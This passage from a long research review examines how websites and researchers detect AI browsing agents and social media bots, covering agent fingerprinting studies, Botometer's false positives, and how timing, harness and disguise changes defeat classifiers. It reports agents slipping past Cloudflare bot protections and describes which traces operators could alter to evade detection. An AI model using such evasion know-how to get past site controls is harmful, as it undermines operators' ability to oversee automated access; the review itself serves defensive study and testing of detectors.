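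A French study, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), found much the same when it tested 12 automated tools, six of them agents, against nine kinds or combinations of protection. Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools let through most of the agents and even very simple scrapers that openly identified themselves. The researchers think this was because the requests came from university addresses with good reputations. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every protection in the study when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

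### Telling one model from another

In FP-Agent, each agent came with its own harness, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the harness alone. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) removed that clue by running 14 models in the same harness. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either answering questions with Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, keys, scrolling and navigation, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 behavioural features.

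The paper's headline result, an F1 score of up to 96%, comes from one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing would have scored about 7%, so the models clearly behaved differently from one another, but the classifier was often wrong about individual sessions. Its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 66% to 75%, and its lowest score for any model was 45%.

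It also needed a fairly long visit. When the researchers gave it only the first part of each session, the average F1 rose slowly:

| Events observed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| Whole session | 0.75 |

Every key press counts as an event, so a visitor can use up ten of them by typing one word into a search box.

F1 also fell steadily as the researchers added more candidate models, from about 0.97 with only two. A public website might receive visits from many more than 14 models, in many harnesses. The classifier did badly on unfamiliar sites too, scoring 0.30 on Amazon after training on Wikipedia. When the harness changed, it performed at roughly chance level.

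Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well the classifier could recognise that a model was new by leaving each model out of its training data in turn. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a session from the missing model looks less familiar to the classifier than a session from one of the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks, so its sessions on those tasks tended to look more familiar than those of the known models, even though it was among the easiest models to identify when the classifier had examples of it.

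New models pose a serious problem for attribution because a classifier may confidently identify one as an older model, and its output may show no sign of the error.

The researchers also checked whether ability explained how easy a model was to identify, and found no significant correlation between identifiability and the number of questions answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. With only 14 models, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. UI-TARS finished only 10 of its 75 questions, and an agent that keeps getting stuck may be easy to recognise for that reason.

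The Oxford study had no human participants and assumes that the website already knows the visitor is an agent, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often a person would be flagged as an agent. The study presents identification mainly as a danger to users, since a hostile site that knows which model is visiting can choose an attack that works on that model.

### Recognising the computer or the test

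A classifier can score well by recognising a feature of the experiment rather than a real difference between agents and people. This is especially likely with browser fingerprints when the agents and people use different computers. In FP-Agent, the students used their own computers and the local agents ran on the researchers' computers, so no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. Wang and colleagues warn against expecting this separation outside the laboratory, where agents such as Comet run on their users' own computers.

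Fayolle and colleagues avoided this problem by running the local agents and the human visits on the same two laptops. They recorded 1,383 visits and used only technical features, not typing or mouse movement. Internet addresses alone gave an F1 of 0.54. The opening messages of the encrypted connection, which differ between programs, gave 0.42. Browser fingerprints gave 0.93, and all three together gave 0.993.

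Agents running in the cloud were easy to identify from the connection alone. Local agents looked much like each other and like the people on the same laptops until the researchers added browser fingerprints. The remaining differences came from how each agent set up its browser, such as which permissions it refused. Some agents' "stealth" settings made them easier to spot, because the settings produced combinations of details that no ordinary browser would have.

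The researchers made the human visits themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. That is enough to show that an agent can change the fingerprint of a computer it shares with a person. But the visits capture very little of the variation in people's fingerprints, so the 0.993 figure doesn't give a useful estimate of the false positive rate.

Wang and colleagues and Fayolle and colleagues both found the same fingerprint for ChatGPT Agent, which used a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and reported 13 processor cores. The agent ran on OpenAI's computers, which neither group controlled, so their agreement is good evidence that the fingerprint was a feature of the product. It would stop being useful as soon as OpenAI changed its servers.

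*Whose Agent Are You?* combined both kinds of fingerprint with the timing of requests and details of the connection. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran six agents 30 times each and recruited 30 people. Behavioural features identified every agent and every person correctly. Because each person visited only once, nobody appeared in both the training and the test data, which makes this a fairer test of new people than FP-Agent's. But with only 30 people, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 10%.

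The perfect score was also partly due to the test site. The classifier's features included which pages each visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Only the other two clicked a button that appeared when the pointer passed over a panel. A shop or news site would not have these pages, so a classifier used there would lack some of the clearest differences between the agents.

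All 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to a researcher. This kept the participants' own addresses out of the data, but it also let the classifier identify "human" partly by recognising the laptop. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the machine, the F1 score for detecting humans from the encrypted connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural scores did not change.

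Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connections in this study, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from its connections. The paper suggests that the three may share infrastructure, but the result would have been the same if the researchers ran them all through the same copy of Chrome.

The two American studies also found that the same brands entered text in different ways. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Claude and ChatGPT typed each character and Skyvern pressed no keys. In FP-Agent, Claude usually filled in the whole field at once, ChatGPT Agent pasted, and Skyvern typed the last 20 characters of its text. The studies used different versions and, in Claude's case, a different product. A behavioural fingerprint is therefore evidence of a particular product at a particular time, and an investigator who relies on an old one may rule out the right agent.

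### Detectors that had never encountered an agent

Many websites still use detectors designed to separate people from ordinary bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers on data from people and simulated bots, then tested them on the 1,025 recorded Claude sessions. The classifiers had no label for agents, so they could only label each session as human or bot.

| Type of classifier | Agents labelled human |
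|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, a collection of decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

The XGBoost classifier detected every agent, but it relied on incidental gaps in the data, such as missing scrolling events and missing pointer movement before a click. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and those people hadn't scrolled either. The data recorded their scrolling as zero and the agents' as missing, and this difference in recording may have helped the classifier.

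The researchers checked for this kind of problem in their later classifiers, which did have a label for agents. They removed the features that depended on typing, scrolling and the choice of task, and the classifiers still found every agent. The task is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but differences between the software that recorded the CAPTCHA sessions and the software that recorded Claude's could still explain it.

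The lack of agents in the training data seems to be a more important cause of the older detectors' failure than the number of labels. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these detectors fail because two labels cannot represent three kinds of visitor, but XGBoost also had only two labels, and they acknowledge that a detector trained with agents labelled as bots would recognise them as bots. A website operator who wants to block all automation could therefore add examples of agents to the existing detector, while one who wants to admit shopping assistants and block other bots would need a third label.

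### Fast typing and long pauses

Agents type far faster than people but often pause between actions. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies and sells bot detection, found gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse actions. During these gaps, the harness waits for the model to choose the next action. Once the model has chosen, the harness can enter a whole sentence in a fraction of a second.

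An average can hide this pattern. Suppose an agent pauses for 2.5 seconds and then types a 20-character address at Browser Use's speed. Each character takes about 15.5 milliseconds:

2.5 + 20 × 0.0155 = 2.81 seconds, or 0.14 seconds per character

The students in FP-Agent held each key for 97 milliseconds and waited another 120 milliseconds before pressing the next, so one of them would take about 4.4 seconds to type the same address, or 0.22 seconds per character. The agent's average is not very different, but its keystrokes all come in the last third of a second, while the student's are spread over the whole time.

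The overall length of a visit is an even poorer guide. Most of FP-Agent's agents finished a task within three minutes, but Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, ChatGPT sent its requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs lasted about 700 seconds. Claude and Gemini both kept a regular pace, but Claude was faster. A classifier that used only the timing of requests could recognise several agents and had an F1 of 0.85 across all visitors, but its F1 for people was 0.54, the lowest of any group.

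Keystrokes are better evidence than pauses of which product is visiting, because the harness largely determines typing speed, as the source code of Skyvern and Browser Use shows. Pauses depend more on the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the harness the same, the most useful features for identifying the model were the variation in the gaps between events, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action.

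Detecting an agent may not require measuring its pauses. Choudhary and colleagues designed four features to capture the cycle of waiting and acting, then removed features one at a time to see which their classifier needed. With all four removed, the classifier still caught every agent. The two features that remained were the rate of mouse events and the variation in how long the visitor held down the mouse button, both of which reflect the automation software.

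### People who look like agents

Akamai trained a model to process sequences of mouse events as a language model processes sequences of words. Akamai describes agents' sessions as economical and people's as messier, with more wandering and backtracking. In the agents' sessions, the pointer tended to appear in one place, move to another and click.

Most of the people this model wrongly flagged had opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai considers the confusion reasonable because these people behaved efficiently and left little other evidence to judge. Someone who follows a search result, finds a phone number and clicks it would leave a similar record.

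Such short visits are common on ordinary websites, but the laboratory studies that recruited people did not include them. FP-Agent had students book flights and write forum posts, and *Whose Agent Are You?* gave participants seven pages to work through. These tasks gave the classifier far more evidence than a single click would. The false positive rate on a real site could therefore be higher than in either study, even if the classifier were just as accurate on long visits.

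Waiting for more evidence would help with some visitors. FP-Agent's combined classifier took about a minute to reach its full accuracy, and its behavioural classifier took about three, but many people would have left by then. Akamai expects its model to make fewer of these mistakes if it also receives the average and standard deviation of the time between events, though a visitor who clicks only once leaves very few intervals to measure.

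## People wrongly flagged in tests of social bot detectors

The browser studies each tested their classifiers on a few dozen people. Social media bot detectors have a much longer record, and researchers have checked their mistakes on hundreds of real accounts. Most of this work concerns Botometer, the Twitter tool that missed nearly all of the fox8 botnet. Many studies used Botometer to estimate how much of a political debate came from bots, and later checks found that a large share of the accounts counted as bots belonged to people.

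### How Botometer scored an account

Botometer's makers, who include the fox8 researchers Yang and Menczer, trained a random forest on accounts already labelled human or bot. According to *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), some labels came from people who had read the profiles, and others from lists of celebrities, sellers of fake followers, and decoy accounts that attracted spammers. The forest predicted the labels from the tool's 1,000 or more features, and an account's score was the share of decision trees that classified it as a bot.

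A score of 0.7 therefore meant that 70% of the trees had voted "bot". Users often misread it as a 70% chance that the account was a bot, so the makers switched to a scale from 0 to 5. Version 3 also added a separate estimate of that probability, which assumed that 15% of accounts were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the 15% came from a study that had counted bots with an earlier version of Botometer.

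Most researchers ignored the probability and counted every account above a threshold as a bot. The threshold was usually 0.5, or 2.5 on the newer scale, but it varied. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots, used 0.3 and classed 21.1% of its accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil call this way of counting bots circular, because the researcher's choice of threshold largely determines the result.

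### Known people and known bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer on 4,134 accounts. About half were easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. The rest came from a set that Botometer's makers had labelled. A script requested the scores every day for three months in 2019.

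The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. The AUC was 0.85 overall, compared with the 0.94 that Botometer's makers had reported. It was 0.93 for the American politicians but only 0.77 for the German ones, even though the researchers compared both groups with the same bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then reweighted the data so that bots made up 15% of the accounts. At a strict threshold of 0.76, which an earlier German study had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With the German politicians as the human group, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people. These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the people in the first case and 5.6% in the second.

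Language may not explain the whole difference between the two countries. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 47% of Congress members on Twitter in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019. They suspected that its makers had added those accounts to the training data in between. If so, Botometer may have done well on American politicians because it was tested on accounts it had been trained on.

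The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 27.2% of the self-declared bots. A study that collected scores on a single day could have classified these accounts as human or bot, depending on the day.

### Accounts that studies had called bots

Gallwitz and Kreil ran similar tests on other groups of known people in May 2019. Botometer wrongly flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. Famous people and journalists are not typical Twitter users, so the researchers also examined the kinds of account that published studies had counted as bots.

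Gallwitz and Kreil began by repeating a study of the 2017 German election, which had estimated that 9.9% of the political parties' followers were bots. Twenty months later, with the same threshold of 0.76, the method classed 270,572 of 521,991 followers as bots, or 52%. They took 109 of these accounts at regular intervals from the list, read their posts, looked for unusual timing and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet, including that of a woman who had asked Microsoft for help and never received a reply.

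Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of bots following the parties was zero. But their sample was small enough that, by the 3/*n* rule, up to about 2.8% of the flagged accounts, or 7,400, could still have been bots. They also had to collect new data because the first study's data had not been shared, so they may not have examined any of the accounts that study counted.

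Their second check avoided that problem. Researchers who had studied vaccine-critical tweets gave them the list of 197,971 accounts, out of 5.1 million, that Botometer had scored above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the other 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, including those of a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Kampala and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were in the data only because they had shared an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

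If that sample was representative, about 190,000 of the flagged accounts belonged to people. That is less than 4% of the 5.1 million accounts, but about 24 in 25 flags were wrong. Twitter may have removed some of the 11 missing accounts for being bots, in which case the share of wrong flags would be lower. Even if all 11 were bots, only 16 of the 132 flags would have been right.

### One question about earthquakes

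Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, suggest why detectors do well in their developers' tests but badly elsewhere. They trained small decision trees, with at most four questions in a row, on the datasets researchers normally use to build and compare detectors. For most of the datasets, these trees were nearly as accurate as the best published model.

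On cresci-2017, one of the most popular datasets, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found people by searching for that word. On another dataset, TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, about five points below the best model. Verified accounts in that dataset had been automatically labelled as human.

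Neither question has much to do with automation. A complex model trained on the same accounts can learn the same shortcuts, which are much harder to notice among hundreds of features.

Hays and colleagues also tested random forests on each of ten datasets in turn, after training them on the other nine. On six of the ten, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for bots and for people) was between 52% and 57%, when guessing would give 50%. The three best results, from 77% to 84%, were for datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the others.

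These forests used only three or four features, such as the number of followers, so Botometer might have done better. But Botometer's makers had found the same weakness when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. Some AUC scores fell below 0.5, which means the model tended to rank people as more bot-like than the bots.

### The defenders' replies

Yang and Menczer answered these criticisms with other bot researchers in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which argues that the critics judged Botometer by the wrong definition. Botometer's makers count any partly automated account as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil counted an account as a social bot only if it pretended to be human and served a malicious purpose, so they would not count an automatic feed of job adverts.

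The choice of definition explains only a few of the errors. Under the broader definition, Botometer was right about five of the 121 accounts in the vaccine study instead of none. Botometer's makers suggested that some of the 27 politicians it had flagged in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test might use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked and found one, whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

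Cresci and colleagues also object to testing a general detector on public figures, because social media teams often run their accounts. The objection is fair for the tests on Congress and Nobel laureates, but not for the hand checks on ordinary users. They have a stronger case against Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", since that paper examined only one detector. Platforms have removed some accounts after researchers identified them as bots, and have independently removed others that researchers also identified.

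Hays and colleagues used their rules to show what the datasets contained and did not propose them as detectors. This weakens the main objection from Cresci and colleagues, that it is unfair to compare a rule trained on one dataset with a general-purpose tool because the rule will naturally do well on that dataset. Cresci and colleagues also argue that some bias is unavoidable, because the accounts in a botnet share an operator and therefore resemble each other, and nobody can take a random sample of botnets that are still hidden. That explains odd patterns among the bots well, but it does not explain why a group of humans had all tweeted about earthquakes.

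Botometer's makers had also warned against treating its score as a final judgment on an account. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of scores in two groups of accounts, or repeating an analysis with several thresholds. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) follows the second suggestion, with thresholds from 2.5 to 4 in steps of 0.1. This tests whether a finding depends on the threshold, but not whether the accounts above it are bots. Comparing the spread of scores has problems too. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups with exactly the same proportion of bots could have quite different spreads.

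Botometer's makers also kept retraining it. Version 4, released in 2020, has a separate classifier for each type of bot, and *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 on test data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that this version performs better overall. However, its training data included the politicians and bots from their study, so accurate results on those accounts would no longer be evidence that it works on accounts it wasn't trained on. In May 2022, Botometer still gave President Biden's official account a bot score of 3.8 out of 5.

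Both sides recommend checking a sample of the flagged accounts by hand. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

### Labels and human judges

Retraining can't correct a detector if its training labels are wrong. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data in 2019 came from a study of spammy accounts, which its researchers had never claimed were automated. Other accounts were labeled as bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow each other to gain followers.

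People assigned many of the labels by reading profiles. Hays and colleagues note that these labelers often agree, but that their agreement is not evidence that they are right. They can share the same mistaken idea of what a bot looks like, and experiments have found that people are quicker to suspect accounts whose politics they oppose.

Language models have made the text of a post even less useful to human judges. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), participants tried to tell real product reviews from ones written by a model. Their confidence averaged 67%, but they called 35.8% of the fake reviews and 34.2% of the real ones fake. A verdict of "fake" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which made it almost useless as evidence.

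Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine writing. This held for all six models, including small ones. Accuracy dropped after about 30 articles, which is a concern for anyone paying people to label thousands of accounts.

Human raters did better in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected that a model had written 17.9% of the answers to an online survey, and automatic checks had also flagged 80% of the respondents who gave those answers. The study attributes this mainly to respondents making little effort to hide their use of AI. An investigator who can examine a whole account also has evidence beyond the text, such as the account's posting times and the apps it uses.

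### Accounts run by language models

Newer detectors try to find accounts whose posts come from language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two detectors of AI-written text on all of a user's tweets, then combines the results with features of the account's behaviour. This method relies on a bot's tweets looking machine-written. Tweets by someone who writes in a second language and asks a chatbot to correct every post may look machine-written too, so the behavioural features have to distinguish that person from a bot.

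Text alone is still an unreliable way to tell whether a person wrote a post. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), the best classifier for separating people's replies on X from generated ones had an average F1 score of 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English.

Other researchers use language models as the detectors. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, gave models a few examples and asked them to classify accounts from three older datasets. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy, and together these determine the false positive rate:

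| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 27% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 20% |
| Cresci-2017 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 10% |

The models were versions of Llama and Mistral from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The datasets also predate ChatGPT, so these error rates come from tests on ordinary bots.

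*MAG-Bot* (2026) uses several language models to separately examine an account's behaviour, writing and context, and another model then decides whether the account is a bot. It found more of the bots that a single model had missed, especially accounts with little activity and a believable persona. But it also wrongly flagged more institutional accounts and more accounts that people ran within a narrow role. A museum's account that only announces exhibitions might look much like a bot with a fixed persona.

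*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of two commercial AI-text detectors on university application essays too old to have come from ChatGPT. Both detectors had very low false positive rates. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less certain results and counted essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing. It also rose when they counted applicants instead of essays, because each applicant had submitted several.

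This would be a serious problem on social media, where one person may have hundreds of posts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one post in 200, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of a person's 200 posts is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

A site that treated a single flagged post as proof would therefore accuse most of its regular users. Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts, as Yang and Menczer did for fox8, avoids this problem, but their detector still flagged many ordinary accounts.

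### Who gets flagged

Botometer wrongly flagged both people who posted a great deal and people who had barely posted. In a study of the debate over masks during the pandemic, it flagged 29 of 500 randomly chosen accounts. The researchers read all 500 and found no bots, and they thought many of the flagged users simply posted a lot. Gallwitz and Kreil found that a new account with a single tweet always received a score near the maximum.

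People who post in languages other than English may also be misclassified more often. Botometer offered one score for English accounts and a universal score meant for any language. In a test on German politicians and German bots, the English score had an AUC of 0.69 and the universal score had an AUC of 0.76.

Scheduling and cross-posting tools create a different problem, because the automation is real. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* notes that journalists, academics and companies legitimately automate some of their posts. One account in the vaccine study belonged to a hospital doctor who had used a service to post about hospital topics for a year and had gained 11 followers. Botometer's label was correct by its makers' definition, but it would have been a poor reason to suspend him. None of these studies tested people who use assistive software. Dictation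 software can enter a whole sentence without any keystrokes, so a website that looks for browsing agents might be especially likely to flag people who depend on dictation.

The consequences of a wrong flag depend on how people use it. Researchers may remove real people from their data, as *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025) could have done by labelling every account that scored above 0.5 a bot. By contrast, *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who shared fake news, manually reviewed the 272 users who scored above 0.4 and kept them all because of Botometer's known false positives. Ordinary users can also act on scores. Hays and colleagues mention a BotSentinel browser extension that makes it easy to block accounts the service classifies as bots.

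Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, found more than nine million tweets from 2007 to 2022 that accused another user of being a bot. One account received 1,321 direct accusations from 983 people. Until 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these tweets included "software" and "script". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and most accusations came up in arguments about subjects such as elections and vaccines.

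Assenmacher and colleagues also looked up the Botometer scores of 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused. More of the scores were low than high, and after 2016 the number of accusers had almost no relationship with the score. Botometer is unreliable, so these scores can't establish how many of the accused were people. Deleted and suspended accounts, which may have included many real bots, were also missing. The change in language is better evidence that "bot" had become an insult, so such accusations are unsafe to use as labels for training a detector.

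These studies document mistaken labels and accusations, but not wrongful suspensions. Cresci and colleagues treat platforms' removal of accounts after bot research as a success, but don't say whether any account owners objected. Outsiders would know only if the platforms published their appeals.

### Testing agent detectors on people

Developers of agent detectors can avoid some of these mistakes by testing on new populations. Hays and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, and developers of detectors for browsing agents could do the same with whole websites, harnesses and groups of people. A random split of the same sessions is a much easier test, as FP-Agent's lower scores on unfamiliar tasks showed. The human group should include people who use password managers, scheduling services and assistive software, since an average over mostly typical users would hide the detector's errors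 on them.

A published false positive rate is useful only with the threshold that produced it and the number of different people tested. The rate should be reported per person as well as per visit or post, because someone who visits a site every day could be wrongly flagged on any of those visits.

Appeals help people who are wrongly flagged and can also improve the detector. Botometer's users reported about 500 accounts they thought it had misjudged, and its makers labelled these by hand and added them to the training data. In the version that Hays and colleagues analysed, 380 of the accounts were labelled "human" and 139 "bot". Whoever reviews an appeal should have evidence that the detector didn't use, such as the platform's record of which app sent each post, because a reviewer who only reads the posts may do little better than the people who guessed at product reviews.

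## Whether the signals last as agents improve and operators adapt

A detector that passes careful tests can still stop working when the accounts it looks for change. Twitter's bots had already changed enough to defeat existing detectors before ChatGPT appeared.

### Three waves of Twitter bots

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) divides Twitter's bots into three waves. Until about 2011, most had sparse profiles and few followers. Bots in the second wave had fuller profiles and often followed one another. By 2013, Chao Yang and other researchers had built a classifier for these bots. It worked well at first but failed on the third wave, which spread from 2016. Those bots used stolen photographs, had many real followers, and hid a few malicious messages among ordinary ones.

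*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied three groups of the newer bots. One group of 991 accounts promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. Each account posted a few unremarkable tweets a day, but whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. The other two groups advertised a mobile app and products on Amazon.

When the researchers checked, between 95% and 99.6% of the accounts in these groups were still on Twitter, compared with 96.5% of genuine accounts. Twitter had suspended 73.5% of a set of purchased fake followers and 99% of a group of simple scam bots. But 89% of another group, dating from about 2009, were also still on the site, so survival wasn't limited to the newest bots. Paid participants recognised 91% of the older bots they were shown but only 24% of the newer ones. BotOrNot, an early version of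 Botometer, had an F1 score of 0.29 on the Rome bots and 0.76 on the Amazon ones.

Two methods that compared accounts with each other did much better, with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.98. One, which some of the same researchers had developed, turns each account's actions into a string of letters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. Cresci and colleagues argue that a large enough group of bots will leave traces, however convincing each one is, because the bots have a common goal.

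Those scores probably overstate how well the group methods work. The researchers had labelled the bots by looking for accounts that behaved similarly, so a method that also looks for similar behaviour would tend to agree with the labels. Both the labelling and the methods could have missed bots that behaved differently from the rest.

Cresci also points out that researchers usually start work on a new detector only after noticing accounts that the old ones miss, which gives operators a head start. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) tried to reduce that delay by simulating how existing bots might evolve. The simulated bots escaped the detectors of the time, but they also gave developers examples before real operators had produced anything similar. Researchers still don't know how closely such simulations resemble future bots.

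### Changing an agent's timing, instructions and harness

The Oxford study of 14 models directly tests what happens when agents change. Its classifiers identify which model is driving an agent, so the results apply to attribution, not to telling agents from people.

In the first test, Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between the agents' actions. A classifier trained without the delays did much worse as they grew longer. Retraining on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links.

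The researchers also told four models to follow the same browsing procedure while shopping on Amazon. In another test, they moved six models to a different harness.

| Change | F1 from guessing | F1 before | F1 after the change | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed browsing procedure | About 0.25 | 0.917 | 0.443 | 0.955 |
| Different harness | About 0.17 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |

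Retraining for the harness test used pooled sessions from both harnesses. With the fixed procedure, the retrained classifier scored slightly higher than the original had. The shared instructions had changed how the models behaved, but the models still behaved differently from one another.

Switching the software that served three of the models had much less effect. Classifiers still scored 0.83 to 0.84 without retraining, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

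Retraining takes little time or data. Fitting a classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds, and training on less than a third of the recorded sessions gave nearly the full accuracy. Getting labelled examples of the new behaviour is harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues knew which model had produced each session because they had run the sessions themselves, and the whole collection took about three days and $2,890 in model fees.

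A website can do the same with a commercial agent by sending it to the site's own pages, but not with a stranger's private harness. To label that operator's visits, the website would already have to know which ones they were, which is what the detector is meant to identify. A leaked error or a provider's records might identify a few of those visits, which could then help to find the rest.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how quickly the website can update it. If an operator changes its software every 30 days and the website takes 20 days to collect and label enough new sessions, the detector is up to date for only 10 of every 30 days.

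Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could watch for sessions unlike those of any known model and collect new examples when they appear. But their classifiers were often poor at recognising when a model was unfamiliar, so a site that relied on this method might not notice that anything had changed.

The Munich study of Claude sessions was more encouraging for defenders. Choudhary and colleagues disguised the agent's pointer movements in four increasingly realistic ways, the last using recordings of real people. They had trained their classifier only on undisguised agents, yet it detected all 1,274 disguised sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, its true miss rate for these disguises is probably below 0.24%.

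The disguises failed because they changed the pointer's path but not the automation software, which still produced events differently from a physical mouse. Every session used the same automation software, and the researchers excluded approaches that bypass it. The result shows that this trace can remain detectable despite a determined attempt to imitate people, as long as the software stays the same. The Oxford classifiers' failure when the harness changed is consistent with this.

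### The comment farm that stopped

Four Moltbook accounts that often commented on the same post about 12 seconds apart provide some evidence from outside the laboratory on whether timing signals last. Li reports that the 12-second pattern was gone from the data for February 5 to 10, 2026, and that the accounts had switched to sending comments in batches, less than a second apart, before they stopped.

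The switch may not have happened. The 12-second figure is the median gap between different accounts' comments on the same post, while the later figure seems to be the gap between consecutive comments on any post. On February 5 the accounts together were already averaging more than one comment a second, so the very short gaps may have been there all along. Li also credits an intervention by Moltbook with the fall in the accounts' activity, so the operator may simply have lost access.

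Even so, a filter built around the 12-second gap would have been useless within days, because other busy accounts had partly replaced that activity and posted at different intervals. One posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, with a median gap of 2.2 seconds, and another posted 6,705, most often three seconds apart. A limit on comments per hour would have affected all of them, because they all posted at high volume.

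### What produces each trace

Leaked errors come from faults that operators can fix once they notice them, as CyberCX saw Green Cicada do. A search for one phrase, such as "as an AI language model", will therefore find fewer leaks over time. Leaks in general may continue for longer because each new harness can have new faults, like the ones that caused the two leaks from 2026.

Many timing patterns are design choices. Skyvern and Browser Use set their typing speeds in code, and Moltbook changed its recommended heartbeat by editing its instructions. Developers can remove such a pattern without knowing that anyone was using it to detect agents. They have less control over the pauses while a model computes, but these get shorter as models and hardware get faster.

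Constant activity is harder for operators to give up because it gets more work done. An account active for only 16 hours a day would do a third less work than one that never stopped, so the operator would need 50% more accounts to make up the difference, each with its own registration and connection.

Every agent also has to run on a computer and reach websites from an address. This trace will last, but it may become less useful for identifying who is responsible. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that each Dot, OpenAI's new personal agent, gets its own cloud computer, as each Muse does. More and more unrelated agents will therefore share a hosting provider.

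Even with better software, bots that work toward the same goal risk being linked by their behavior. The Rome bots were convincing individually, but they all had to promote the same candidate. Retweeting him later or less often would have made them harder to connect, but probably also less useful to his campaign.

Billing records are rarely visible to outsiders, but they are likely to remain useful for longer than leaked errors or timing patterns, because someone has to pay for the computing. Cheaper models reduce the bills, and a model run on the operator's own machine produces no bill from a model provider, but rented servers, domains and subscriptions still leave records.

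### Old accounts and new text

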